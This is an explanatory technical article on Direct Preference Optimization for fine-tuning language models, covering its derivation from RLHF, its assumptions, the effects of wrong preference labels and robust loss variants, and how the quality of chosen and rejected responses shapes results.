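# Known Failure Modes of Direct Preference Optimization

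## What does DPO train a model to do?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example has a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that a judge preferred. Training raises the model's probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to get the result that developers had sought with reinforcement learning. It needs no separate model to score responses, and the model doesn't have to generate text during training. People took a few months to find settings that worked, which were surprisingly low learning rates according to Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. DPO then spread quickly. Developers used it for Zephyr-β in October 2023, and later for Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron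 4 340B.

Researchers have since attributed four weaknesses to DPO. It depends on good preference data, it can fail when the data do not match the model being trained, it has trouble with preferences that are slight or that judges disagree on, and its results can vary considerably with one parameter, beta. All four stem from the loss function and the conditions under which it is the right loss to use.

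### Preference pairs and RLHF

A freshly pretrained language model only continues text. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches it to imitate example responses. Good examples are expensive, and Rafailov and colleagues note that judgements of relative quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. DPO therefore trains on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, with the one the judge prefers labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The judge may be a person, but most DPO training now relies on labels from a strong language model, according to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a 2026 course on post-training.

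The established way to use such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adds two stages after SFT. Developers first train a reward model to score chosen responses higher than rejected ones. This model is typically the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. At this stage the language model is usually called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward responses with higher scores. The algorithm most often compared with DPO is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. PPO also needs another network, a critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*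 (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the critic adds to PPO's computation and memory requirements.

A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Unrestrained training can push the policy toward odd text that the reward model overrates, or toward the same high-scoring answer every time. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the SFT model from which training starts. DPO keeps this penalty implicitly.

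### The derivation

The formulas below concern a single prompt, which the notation omits, and two possible responses to it, A and B. The policy gives response A with probability π(A), and the reference model gives it with probability π₀(A).

The derivation begins with a link between rewards and judgements. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, each response has a reward r, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

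P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Under this formula, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the rewards differ by 1, and a 95% chance if they differ by 3. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. RLHF trains the reward model by maximum likelihood, adjusting r to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible under the formula.

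The second ingredient is the objective of the reinforcement learning stage:

maximise [average reward of the policy's responses] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence (KL) measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log(π(A)/π₀(A)) over responses A drawn from the policy π. The parameter β sets how strongly the objective penalises that movement.

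PPO works toward the maximum by repeated sampling, yet the maximum also has an exact formula. With the penalty inside the average, the quantity to maximise is the average of r(A) − β log(π(A)/π₀(A)). Dividing by −β turns the task into minimising the average of

log [ π(A) / (π₀(A) × e^(r(A)/β)) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator, summed over all possible responses, came to 1. It does not, so divide it by its sum, Z. The expression then becomes the KL divergence between the policy and the rescaled denominator, minus log Z, and Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy, π⋆, is therefore the rescaled denominator itself:

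π⋆(A) = π₀(A) × e^(r(A)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A smaller β makes the factor grow more steeply. The formula can't be used directly to train a model, because Z is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute.

Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the same formula for the reward:

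r(A) = β × log(π⋆(A)/π₀(A)) + β × log Z

The logarithm of a response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model is the log-ratio of that response. Beta times the log-ratio is its implicit reward. Now put this expression for r into the Bradley–Terry formula. Only the difference r(A) − r(B) counts there, and the term β log Z is the same for both responses, since it depends on the prompt alone. It cancels:

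P(A over B) = σ(β × log-ratio(A) − β × log-ratio(B))

Everything on the right is now something a computer can work out from two language models. The last step is to put the policy in training where π⋆ stood and to fit it to the recorded judgements by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model:

margin = β × [log-ratio(chosen) − log-ratio(rejected)]

DPO loss = −log σ(margin), averaged over all preference pairs

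This takes a few lines of code. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments the model builds text from. Developers can compute and store the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, which cuts peak memory by about half, according to Lambert.

DPO fits a reward model whose optimal policy is the language model itself. Lambert considers it a common misunderstanding that DPO does without a reward model. DPO writes the reward as β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for a response, and Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form loses no generality. Reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone predict the same judgements and have the same optimal policy, and exactly one function in each such group has this form. The proof requires a reference model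 that gives every response a probability above zero. It also treats the policy as a table in which every probability can take any value, unlike any real language model.

### What one training step does

The gradient of the loss, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, has a simple structure. For one pair it is

−β × σ(−margin) × [gradient of log π(chosen) − gradient of log π(rejected)]

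Training moves against this gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(−margin) weights each pair by the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected response is the better one. Pairs that the implicit rewards still rank wrongly get a weight above one half, and pairs with a large positive margin contribute almost nothing.

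For example, consider one pair with β = 0.1. The policy and the reference model are identical at the start of training, so both log-ratios and the margin are 0, the loss is log 2 (about 0.69) and the weight is 0.5. If the chosen response later has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3, the policy gives the chosen response about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected response about a twentieth of its own. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5, the loss is about 0.47 and the weight is about 0.38.

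The odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of nearly 150, but the pair still has three quarters of its initial weight. The two log-ratios would have to differ by about 29 for the weight to fall to 0.05. When beta is small, a modest margin therefore corresponds to a very large change in the model's probabilities.

Log-ratios of −2 and −7 would give the same margin of 0.5. The loss and the weight would also be the same, because they depend only on the difference between the log-ratios, even though the chosen response would have fallen to about 14% of its original probability. A fall in the probability of chosen responses while the loss improves is called likelihood displacement, and it is common enough that Lambert's lecture shows it in a real training run of a small model.

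The weight matters, as Rafailov and colleagues found when they tried an objective without it, which simply raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" until it reached the length limit. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without the weight, training keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses. Under DPO, this effect becomes weak once the margin between the chosen and rejected responses is large enough.

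### The odds at the ideal optimum

What would the policy look like if training succeeded completely? Let p be the share of judgements that favour A over B, with many judges or many repeated judgements. At the ideal optimum the formula for P(A over B) reproduces p exactly. Inverting σ gives

log(p/(1−p)) = β × [log-ratio(A) − log-ratio(B)]

Dividing by β, writing out the log-ratios and taking exponentials then gives the policy's odds between the two responses:

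π⋆(A)/π⋆(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (p/(1−p))^(1/β)

The policy's odds of producing response A rather than response B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the judges' odds of preferring A, with the judges' odds raised to the power 1/β. If β = 1 and the reference model finds A and B equally likely, the policy's odds match the judges' odds, so a 60–40 split gives 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the exponent is 10 and the same split gives odds of about 58 to 1. An even split leaves the reference odds unchanged for any β.

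This sharpening follows from the KL-penalised objective, which DPO shares with RLHF. With a perfect reward model, a perfect optimiser and the same beta, RLHF would produce the same odds. At this level, any criticism of DPO for turning mild majorities into near-certainties therefore applies to RLHF as well.

### First results, and what the derivation assumes

DPO performed well in the 2023 experiments. In the cleanest one, GPT-2-large had to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, and an existing sentiment classifier served as both the judge and the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs from each set. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. On the Reddit summarization task, with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, GPT-4 preferred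 DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters chose DPO's summary over PPO's 58% of the time.

The comparison on dialogue was more limited because the only available PPO model did no better than an untuned base model. As a substitute for PPO, the researchers sampled 128 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this method. No model in the paper had more than 6 billion parameters. Lambert reports that several later comparisons put DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning.

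DPO has been proven to match RLHF only under ideal conditions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) lists most of these conditions, and each corresponds to a weakness in DPO.

- Judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one reward for each response that holds for all judges. Label noise, meaning pairs with the chosen and rejected marks the wrong way round, breaks this condition when it goes beyond the randomness in the model, and training then pushes toward the worse response. When judges hold opposed views, DPO fits a single compromise reward that may describe none of them.

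- The pairs come from the reference model. Responses that the model in training has generated itself are on-policy data, and responses from any other source are off-policy data. With off-policy pairs, much of the training can go into text that the model would hardly ever write, while its own habitual mistakes stay as they were.

- The pairs cover enough of the possible responses. Coverage is the extent to which the training responses include those that the trained policy may come to produce. Where it is poor, probability can move to responses that no judge has ever compared.

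- Labels are plentiful, so that the data reveal the share p for each comparison. Most datasets hold a single judgement per pair, which makes the observed share 1 and the odds in the formula infinite. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, a slight preference looks the same as an overwhelming one, and beta no longer determines by itself how far the policy moves.

- The model can represent the optimum. The opposite case, in which no setting of the parameters can represent the true reward, is misspecification, and there the outcome depends on how often each comparison happens to occur in the data.

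The original DPO experiments did not all meet these conditions. Of the three, only the one on film reviews used pairs from the reference model. The Reddit pairs came from a different, similarly trained SFT model, and the dialogue pairs came from a large model whose identity Rafailov and colleagues did not know. For the dialogue data, they first fine-tuned on the chosen responses so that the reference model would resemble the source of the pairs. DPO still worked, which suggests that the conditions are not strict requirements, but how much each departure affects the results has to be tested by experiment.

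### DPO in current training pipelines

DPO still has a role in post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a finished one, though a smaller one than in 2024. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe the standard open recipe in 2024 as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) follows this order and uses DPO to improve reasoning, with pairs built to show a clear gap in quality. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reuses part of that pipeline, with two rounds of SFT followed by DPO. *WildTrace* (October 2026), a paper on detecting training data, still lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of post-training.

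Several developers have changed the method to bring it closer to its assumptions. In *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on Mistral's small models, the current policy generates two responses to each prompt and a reward model ranks them, so the pairs are always on-policy. The developers also replaced the hard chosen-or-rejected label with the reward model's estimated probability of each outcome, which supplies something like the missing p. They found this online version significantly better than DPO on fixed pairs. It loses part of DPO's original appeal because it needs a reward model and newly generated responses during training.

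Others have left DPO out. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a reward model so that the training signal acts on the policy's own responses and not on a fixed dataset. According to Lambert and Timbers, many of the 2026 recipes for the most capable models combine reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own responses and learns from the probabilities that specialist teacher models give to each token. Lambert says that DPO leads to a good, solid model "but not to the best model", and that most laboratories now have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

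## How much do wrong labels harm DPO?

A pair with the wrong label pushes the model toward the worse response, and at the start of training it has the same weight as a correct pair. In theory, a moderate share of random mistakes does little damage, and this held in several experiments with up to 10% or 20% of labels flipped. Mistakes that follow a pattern are much more harmful.

### How often labels are wrong

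Some wrong labels are slips by tired or hurried annotators. Others occur because the labeling standard drifts during a project, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a common source of error. AI judges don't get tired, but a bias in the judge affects the whole dataset. Some apparent errors reflect differences in values, or choices between two responses of about equal quality.

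Nobody can measure the error rate directly, because no dataset includes the true preferences. Researchers usually measure agreement between judges instead, and it is modest. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a widely used dataset of AI-rated responses, three people compared 400 pairs, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other about as often. Random verdicts would have agreed 33% of the time. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports 62.7% agreement between people and 60.5% between people and GPT-3.5. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports kappa values of 0.27 and 0.39 for two human-labelled datasets, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

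These figures overstate how many labels are reversed. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the rest, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie.

Agreement between annotators gives a rough estimate of their error rate if every pair has one right answer and two annotators err independently, each at a rate ε. They then agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 73% agreement for general instructions, which would imply an error rate of about 16%.

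Estimates for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 161,000 human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, are higher. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) cite work estimating the dataset's label noise at more than 25%. Many of the disputed pairs may have no right answer. Among HH-RLHF pairs with low agreement, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) attributed 39% of the problems to harmful suggestions in both responses and 36% to misinformation in both. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) found that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a figure that includes the reward model's own mistakes.

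### Random flips when labels are plentiful

Suppose that judges prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and that a random process then flips 20% of the labels. A now wins in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 of the recorded comparisons. For a true share p and a flip rate ε,

recorded share = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε) × (p − ½)

If a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the split between the two responses moves closer to even, with its distance from 50/50 multiplied by 1 − 2ε. As long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, the better response is still labeled as preferred most of the time.

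At DPO's ideal optimum, the margin equals log(p/(1 − p)). In this example, the flipped labels reduce it from 2.20 to 1.05. With β = 0.1, clean labels would multiply the reference model's odds of A over B by about 3.5 billion, and the noisy labels by about 35,000. The policy still strongly favours A. For this pair, the flips have about the same effect as doubling β.

Flipped labels also limit the margin. If 20% of labels are flipped, a unanimous preference looks like an 80–20 split, so the target margin is log 4, about 1.39, instead of infinite. Random noise can therefore make a model less overconfident. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, for models that predict preferences. Flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's labels lowered this error from 0.183 to 0.086.

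### One label per pair

Each pair usually has only one label, so no correct labels for the same pair can offset a wrong one, and a large model has enough capacity to memorise the error.

DPO's weighting adds to the problem because it gives more weight to pairs whose labels conflict with what the model has learned. Suppose the model has learned from other examples to favour the better response by a margin of 2. A new pair with a correct label then gets a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12, while a similar pair with a flipped label has a margin of −2 and gets a weight of 0.88. If 20% of labels are flipped, the wrong labels together outweigh the correct ones by almost two to one. If the model has to treat similar pairs alike, training reduces the margin to 1.39, where the total weights of the correct and wrong labels are equal. If it can tell the pairs apart, it can instead fit each label separately,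 including the wrong ones.

The harm therefore depends largely on how well the model generalises before it starts to memorise. Im and Li analysed this early stage of training for DPO and two related losses. They assumed that the model represents prompts as vectors in two clusters, one for each of two possible answers. With enough data and tight, well-separated clusters, the error stays near zero until the flip rate ε approaches 50%. For clusters that are harder to separate, the number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic factors, so raising the flip rate from 20% to 40% requires at least nine times as many pairs.

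Im and Li's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B followed this pattern. They trained the model on statements from Anthropic's evaluation datasets and flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels, with ten runs per setting. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the model's representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer. The trend was similar for all three losses, so it is not peculiar to DPO. Accuracy here means telling preferred answers from rejected ones, which is simpler than writing good responses.

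### Errors that follow a pattern

More data can average out random label flips, but it can't remove a bias that the judges share. Suppose 60% of careful judges would prefer the shorter of two answers, which is a log-odds of 0.41 in its favour. If the actual judges have a length bias that shifts the log-odds by 1 toward the longer answer, the shorter answer wins only 36% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same judges would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong preference. With β = 0.1, DPO's optimal policy would multiply the reference model's odds in favour of the longer answer by about 380.

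Confidence can mislead judges in a similar way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write more and less assertive answers and found that assertiveness skewed how often annotators perceived factual errors. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately assertive. In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) found a related fault in AI judges, which sometimes rewarded fluent but weakly supported claims that human raters marked down, particularly claims about rare subjects.

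Deliberate poisoning is the extreme case because an attacker can choose which labels to corrupt, and Im and Li expect a higher risk of error when wrong labels are arranged in the worst possible way.

### What happens when researchers flip labels

Researchers usually test the effect of wrong labels by flipping the chosen and rejected labels in a known share of a dataset's preference pairs, then training on the result. Two of the 2026 papers report results for plain DPO at several flip rates.

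Abas and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. An AI judge had ranked the original responses with help from automatic checks. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and measured how often the chosen response in a test pair had the higher implicit reward. They flipped labels at random in one series of runs and according to length in another, which created a bias toward shorter responses.

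| Labels flipped | GSM8K score, random flips (Abas and colleagues) | HH-RLHF accuracy, random flips (Cho, Kim and Kim) | HH-RLHF accuracy, length-based flips (Cho, Kim and Kim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 56.2% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | not tested | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Randomly flipping 10% of the labels reduced performance only slightly in both experiments. On GSM8K, raising the share to 20% lowered the score by another 8.6 points. Abas and colleagues call this score a win rate, but its value on clean data equals the share of problems solved in their main results. If the score is in fact the share of problems solved, DPO with 20% of labels flipped did worse than the SFT model, which solved 52.3% before any preference training.

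HH-RLHF looks more tolerant of random flips, but its original labels already contain errors. If a quarter of them are wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels raises the error rate only to 35%. Errors in the test labels would also shrink the measured differences between models.

Length-based flips did far more damage than random flips. Flipping 10% of the labels by length lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, almost twice the loss from flipping 40% at random. Accuracy was slightly higher at 20% than at 10%, which suggests that differences of a few points are due to chance, but every result with length-based flips was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

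An earlier study, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), found a similar curve for random noise. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of labels wrong and became harmful at 50%. The paper found no significant difference between three types of noise, which seems to conflict with the results for length. A likely explanation is that the kinds of noise it injected, such as Gaussian noise, don't consistently favour one style of response.

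### Changing the loss

A simple remedy is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed for DPO in 2023. It treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. If L(A, B) is the DPO loss with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one, the smoothed loss is

(1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) + ε × L(rejected, chosen)

For a pair with one label and ε = 0.1, this loss is lowest at a margin of 2.20, so training no longer drives the margin toward infinity. The soft labels in Mistral's Ministral 3 work in a similar way, with a separate probability for each pair. Smoothing limits overconfidence but doesn't correct the flipped labels. In the example with a recorded share of 0.74, smoothing with ε = 0.2 would lower the target share to 0.64 and the margin from 1.05 to 0.59, further from the true margin of 2.20.

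Robust DPO, or rDPO, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the second term instead:

[(1 − ε) × L(chosen, rejected) − ε × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2ε)

When A is truly preferred, the label is right with probability 1 − ε, and the bracket equals (1 − ε)L(A, B) − εL(B, A). With probability ε the label is flipped, and the bracket equals (1 − ε)L(B, A) − εL(A, B). When we average over both cases, the L(B, A) terms cancel and the L(A, B) terms add up to (1 − 2ε)L(A, B). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L(A, B), the loss under a correct label.

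The correction requires the right value of ε, the flip rate. If the true rate is 10%, a preference of 0.90 appears in the data as 0.82. A developer who enters 20% gets a corrected value of 1.03. No finite margin fits a probability above 1, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Guessing too low is safer. With a true rate of 20% and a guess of 10%, the corrected value is 0.80, which is closer to 0.90 than the raw 0.74.

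*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a paper on training reward models with noisy data, suggests estimating the rate of wrong labels by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the dataset. The new labels will contain errors too, and a single rate ignores differences between pairs. In the data that Abas and colleagues used, human agreement ranged from 72% on pairs that were hard to tell apart to 90% on clearer ones.

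The robust loss has another drawback when each pair has only one label. Under ordinary DPO, the weight on a pair approaches zero as its margin grows, but under the robust loss with ε = 0.2 it never falls below one third. The effects of wrong labels cancel only on average over many judgements, so a model that can memorise individual pairs may overfit wrong labels even more than it would under DPO.

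### Reweighting and correcting pairs

Other methods are designed to identify the unreliable pairs. Dr. DPO, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives less weight to pairs with an unusually high loss. In the HH-RLHF experiment, it was more accurate than DPO at every rate of random flips, for example 62.7% to 58.5% at a rate of 30%. With length-based flips, it was less accurate than DPO at rates of 20% and above, and at 40% its accuracy was 44.9%, worse than guessing. Once a model has learned to prefer shorter responses, the correctly labelled pairs that contradict this preference may be the ones with high loss, so Dr. DPO would give less weight to the pairs that could correct the bias.

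Cho, Kim and Kim instead proposed geometric anchoring. At each training step, their method shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces a batch's average margin, then gives less weight to pairs whose margin drops sharply. It did better than DPO and Dr. DPO at every rate of random flips, beating Dr. DPO by up to about a point. With 40% length-based flips, it scored 52.0%, the same as plain DPO. The method is a weak detector of wrong labels. In a test with 20% flips, 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped, so most of the pairs it suppressed had correct labels. Each training step also takes about twice as long as with SimPO, the DPO variant it builds on.

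TUR-DPO uses information beyond the preference labels. For each response, a model extracts a small graph of claims and the support for them, and a verifier estimates whether each claim is correct. TUR-DPO gives less weight to pairs with unstable graphs or doubtful claims, and adds a score for reasoning quality to the margin. With 30% of labels flipped, it scored 51.3% on GSM8K against DPO's 42.1%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the weighting, because Abas and colleagues did not test the two parts separately under noise. On clean data, weighting without the reasoning score gave 58.9%, barely above DPO's 58.7%.

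PLC-DPO goes further and can reverse a label. It begins with ordinary DPO, then compares each pair's margin with a running average. A margin far above the average suggests that the label is right, one far below it suggests a flip, and one close to it suggests a tie. The loss mixes the three possibilities. Cho, Ahn and Yun trained Qwen2.5-7B with PLC-DPO on two datasets and compared the results with ordinary DPO trained on the same labels. PLC-DPO's win rate over DPO was about 50% with the original labels, 56.5% and 60.5% with 20% of labels flipped, and 72.3% and 69.5% with 30% flipped. In a separate test of the components on a smaller model, just reducing the weight of uncertain pairs gave an average win rate of 53.4%, against 59.0% for the full method.

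Because PLC-DPO uses the model's own margins to assess labels, early mistakes could reinforce themselves. Removing both the initial phase of ordinary DPO and a safeguard that limits uncertain corrections lowered the average win rate to 48.9%.

These 2026 comparisons all come from people testing their own methods, and the results depend on how the answers are evaluated. In the main PLC-DPO experiments, a reward model judged the answers and gave PLC-DPO a 76.9% win rate over DPO on 80 questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, the win rate was 61.3%. The win rate on the same questions had a standard deviation of 7 points across three training runs. The PLC-DPO paper also reports poor results for a baseline called rDPO, but its experimental section cites a work on length bias for that baseline, so the figures may not describe the robust loss.

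Injected flips also only approximate the errors already in a dataset. *RLTHF* (2025) tested correction on real labels by reversing those that contradicted a model's preferences. These made up 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. After the reversals, DPO's win rate over the SFT model rose from 51.0% (almost no improvement over SFT) to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR.

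## What responses should the pairs contain?

A model can learn very little from a dataset even when the labels are correct. Both responses may be bad, both may be so good that they barely differ in quality, or the better one may also be three times as long. Researchers seem to disagree about whether absolute or relative quality matters more. Some find that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines the result. Others find that mediocre responses can improve a good model, as long as one is reliably better than the other.

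### How the two sets of responses shape the policy

Take a single prompt. Let C(A) be the frequency of response A among the chosen responses, and R(A) its frequency among the rejected ones. If a developer samples the two sets independently, pairs with A chosen over B occur with frequency C(A) × R(B), and pairs with B chosen over A occur with frequency C(B) × R(A). The ratio of these two frequencies is the odds p/(1 − p) that A beats B in the data. Putting it into the formula for DPO's ideal optimum gives a result that Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, proved without assuming the Bradley–Terry model:

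π⋆(A) = π₀(A) × (C(A)/R(A))^(1/β) / Z

Z again rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Each response's probability depends on how much more common the response is among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones.

If the reference model wrote the rejected responses and β = 1, then R equals π₀, the two cancel, and the optimal policy is C, the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues cite this case to argue that a model is unlikely to end up much better than its chosen responses.

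The formula gives a different result when other models wrote both sets. Suppose that, on some group of maths problems, 60% of the chosen responses are right, compared with 40% of the rejected ones and 70% of the reference model's. If we classify responses only as right or wrong and keep β = 1, the formula multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by (0.6/0.4) / (0.4/0.6) = 2.25. This raises its accuracy from 70% to 84%, whereas SFT on the chosen responses would pull it toward 60%. At β = 0.1 the formula predicts near-perfect accuracy. Real training falls short of that because a model can favour right answers only to the extent that it can distinguish them from wrong ones.

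For a response that appears in neither set, C/R is undefined. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved that the DPO loss doesn't determine the probabilities of such responses, so a policy can minimise the loss and still assign them poor probabilities. They also showed that one training step raises the probability of a response that does appear if it wins more of its comparisons than the implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if it wins fewer. At the start of training, the predicted chance of winning is 50% for every pair, so an excellent response loses probability if the dataset always pairs it with a slightly better one.

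Kim and colleagues recommend adding high-quality responses and refreshing the data over several rounds of training. Their theorem treats each response separately, but a language model does not. When they trained a model on a single pair, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely.

### Evidence that the chosen response matters most

Pan and colleagues tested their theory on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama 3.1 model that had been through SFT but not DPO. Two of them also worked on the paper by Kim and colleagues. They gathered five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them by reward model score. They then ran DPO with β = 0.1 on different pairings of these responses. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to judge chat answers and corrects for the judge's bias toward long ones, while TruthfulQA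 tests for common misconceptions.

| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 58.7 | 79.0 |

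Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response changed it by at most 2.9. Neither change made much difference on GSM8K. A second dataset, with 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, gave a similar pattern on AlpacaEval 2. With this dataset, however, every combination left the model worse at following precise instructions than before DPO.

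Better chosen responses also widen the gap to the rejected ones, so the table alone can't separate the two effects. Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate them. Better chosen responses added 7.1 and 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 in two comparisons where the average gap stayed roughly constant. A wider gap added only 0.8 and 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

They also found that DPO almost turns into SFT when the model writes the rejected responses itself as training goes on. Lowering the probability of all these responses equally has no average effect, because probabilities must sum to 1. That leaves only the push toward the chosen responses and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. On the UltraFeedback prompts, this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for plain SFT on the same chosen responses.

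### Learning from two weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the difference in quality between two responses, the "delta", can be enough to improve a model that already writes better responses than either. In one test, Geng and colleagues kept only the UltraFeedback responses from models weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained two Llama models on them. In another, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model. *Olmo 3* later describes a similar comparison on a 7B reasoning model, with chosen responses from Qwen3-32B and rejected responses from Qwen3-0.6B.

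| Model trained | Chosen over rejected | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Weak UltraFeedback responses | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Weak UltraFeedback responses | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Its own over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, in development | Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

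These are benchmark averages, and the Olmo row uses a different set of benchmarks. In all four cases, training the model to imitate the chosen responses lowered its score, while DPO raised it. The gains for the Llama models are small, but when Geng and colleagues reversed the labels in the third case, the score fell to 63.2, so it mattered which response was labeled as chosen.

Their largest test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the same model that Pan and colleagues used. The official Tülu 3 preference data contain responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged them at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, without checking which was better. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0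 for the official data. The 3B model averages 57.5.

GPT-4o's labels matched the rule "the bigger model is better" on 80.5% of these pairs. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's labels instead of the rule's, the average was 62.9, so the disagreement on about a fifth of the pairs did no visible harm.

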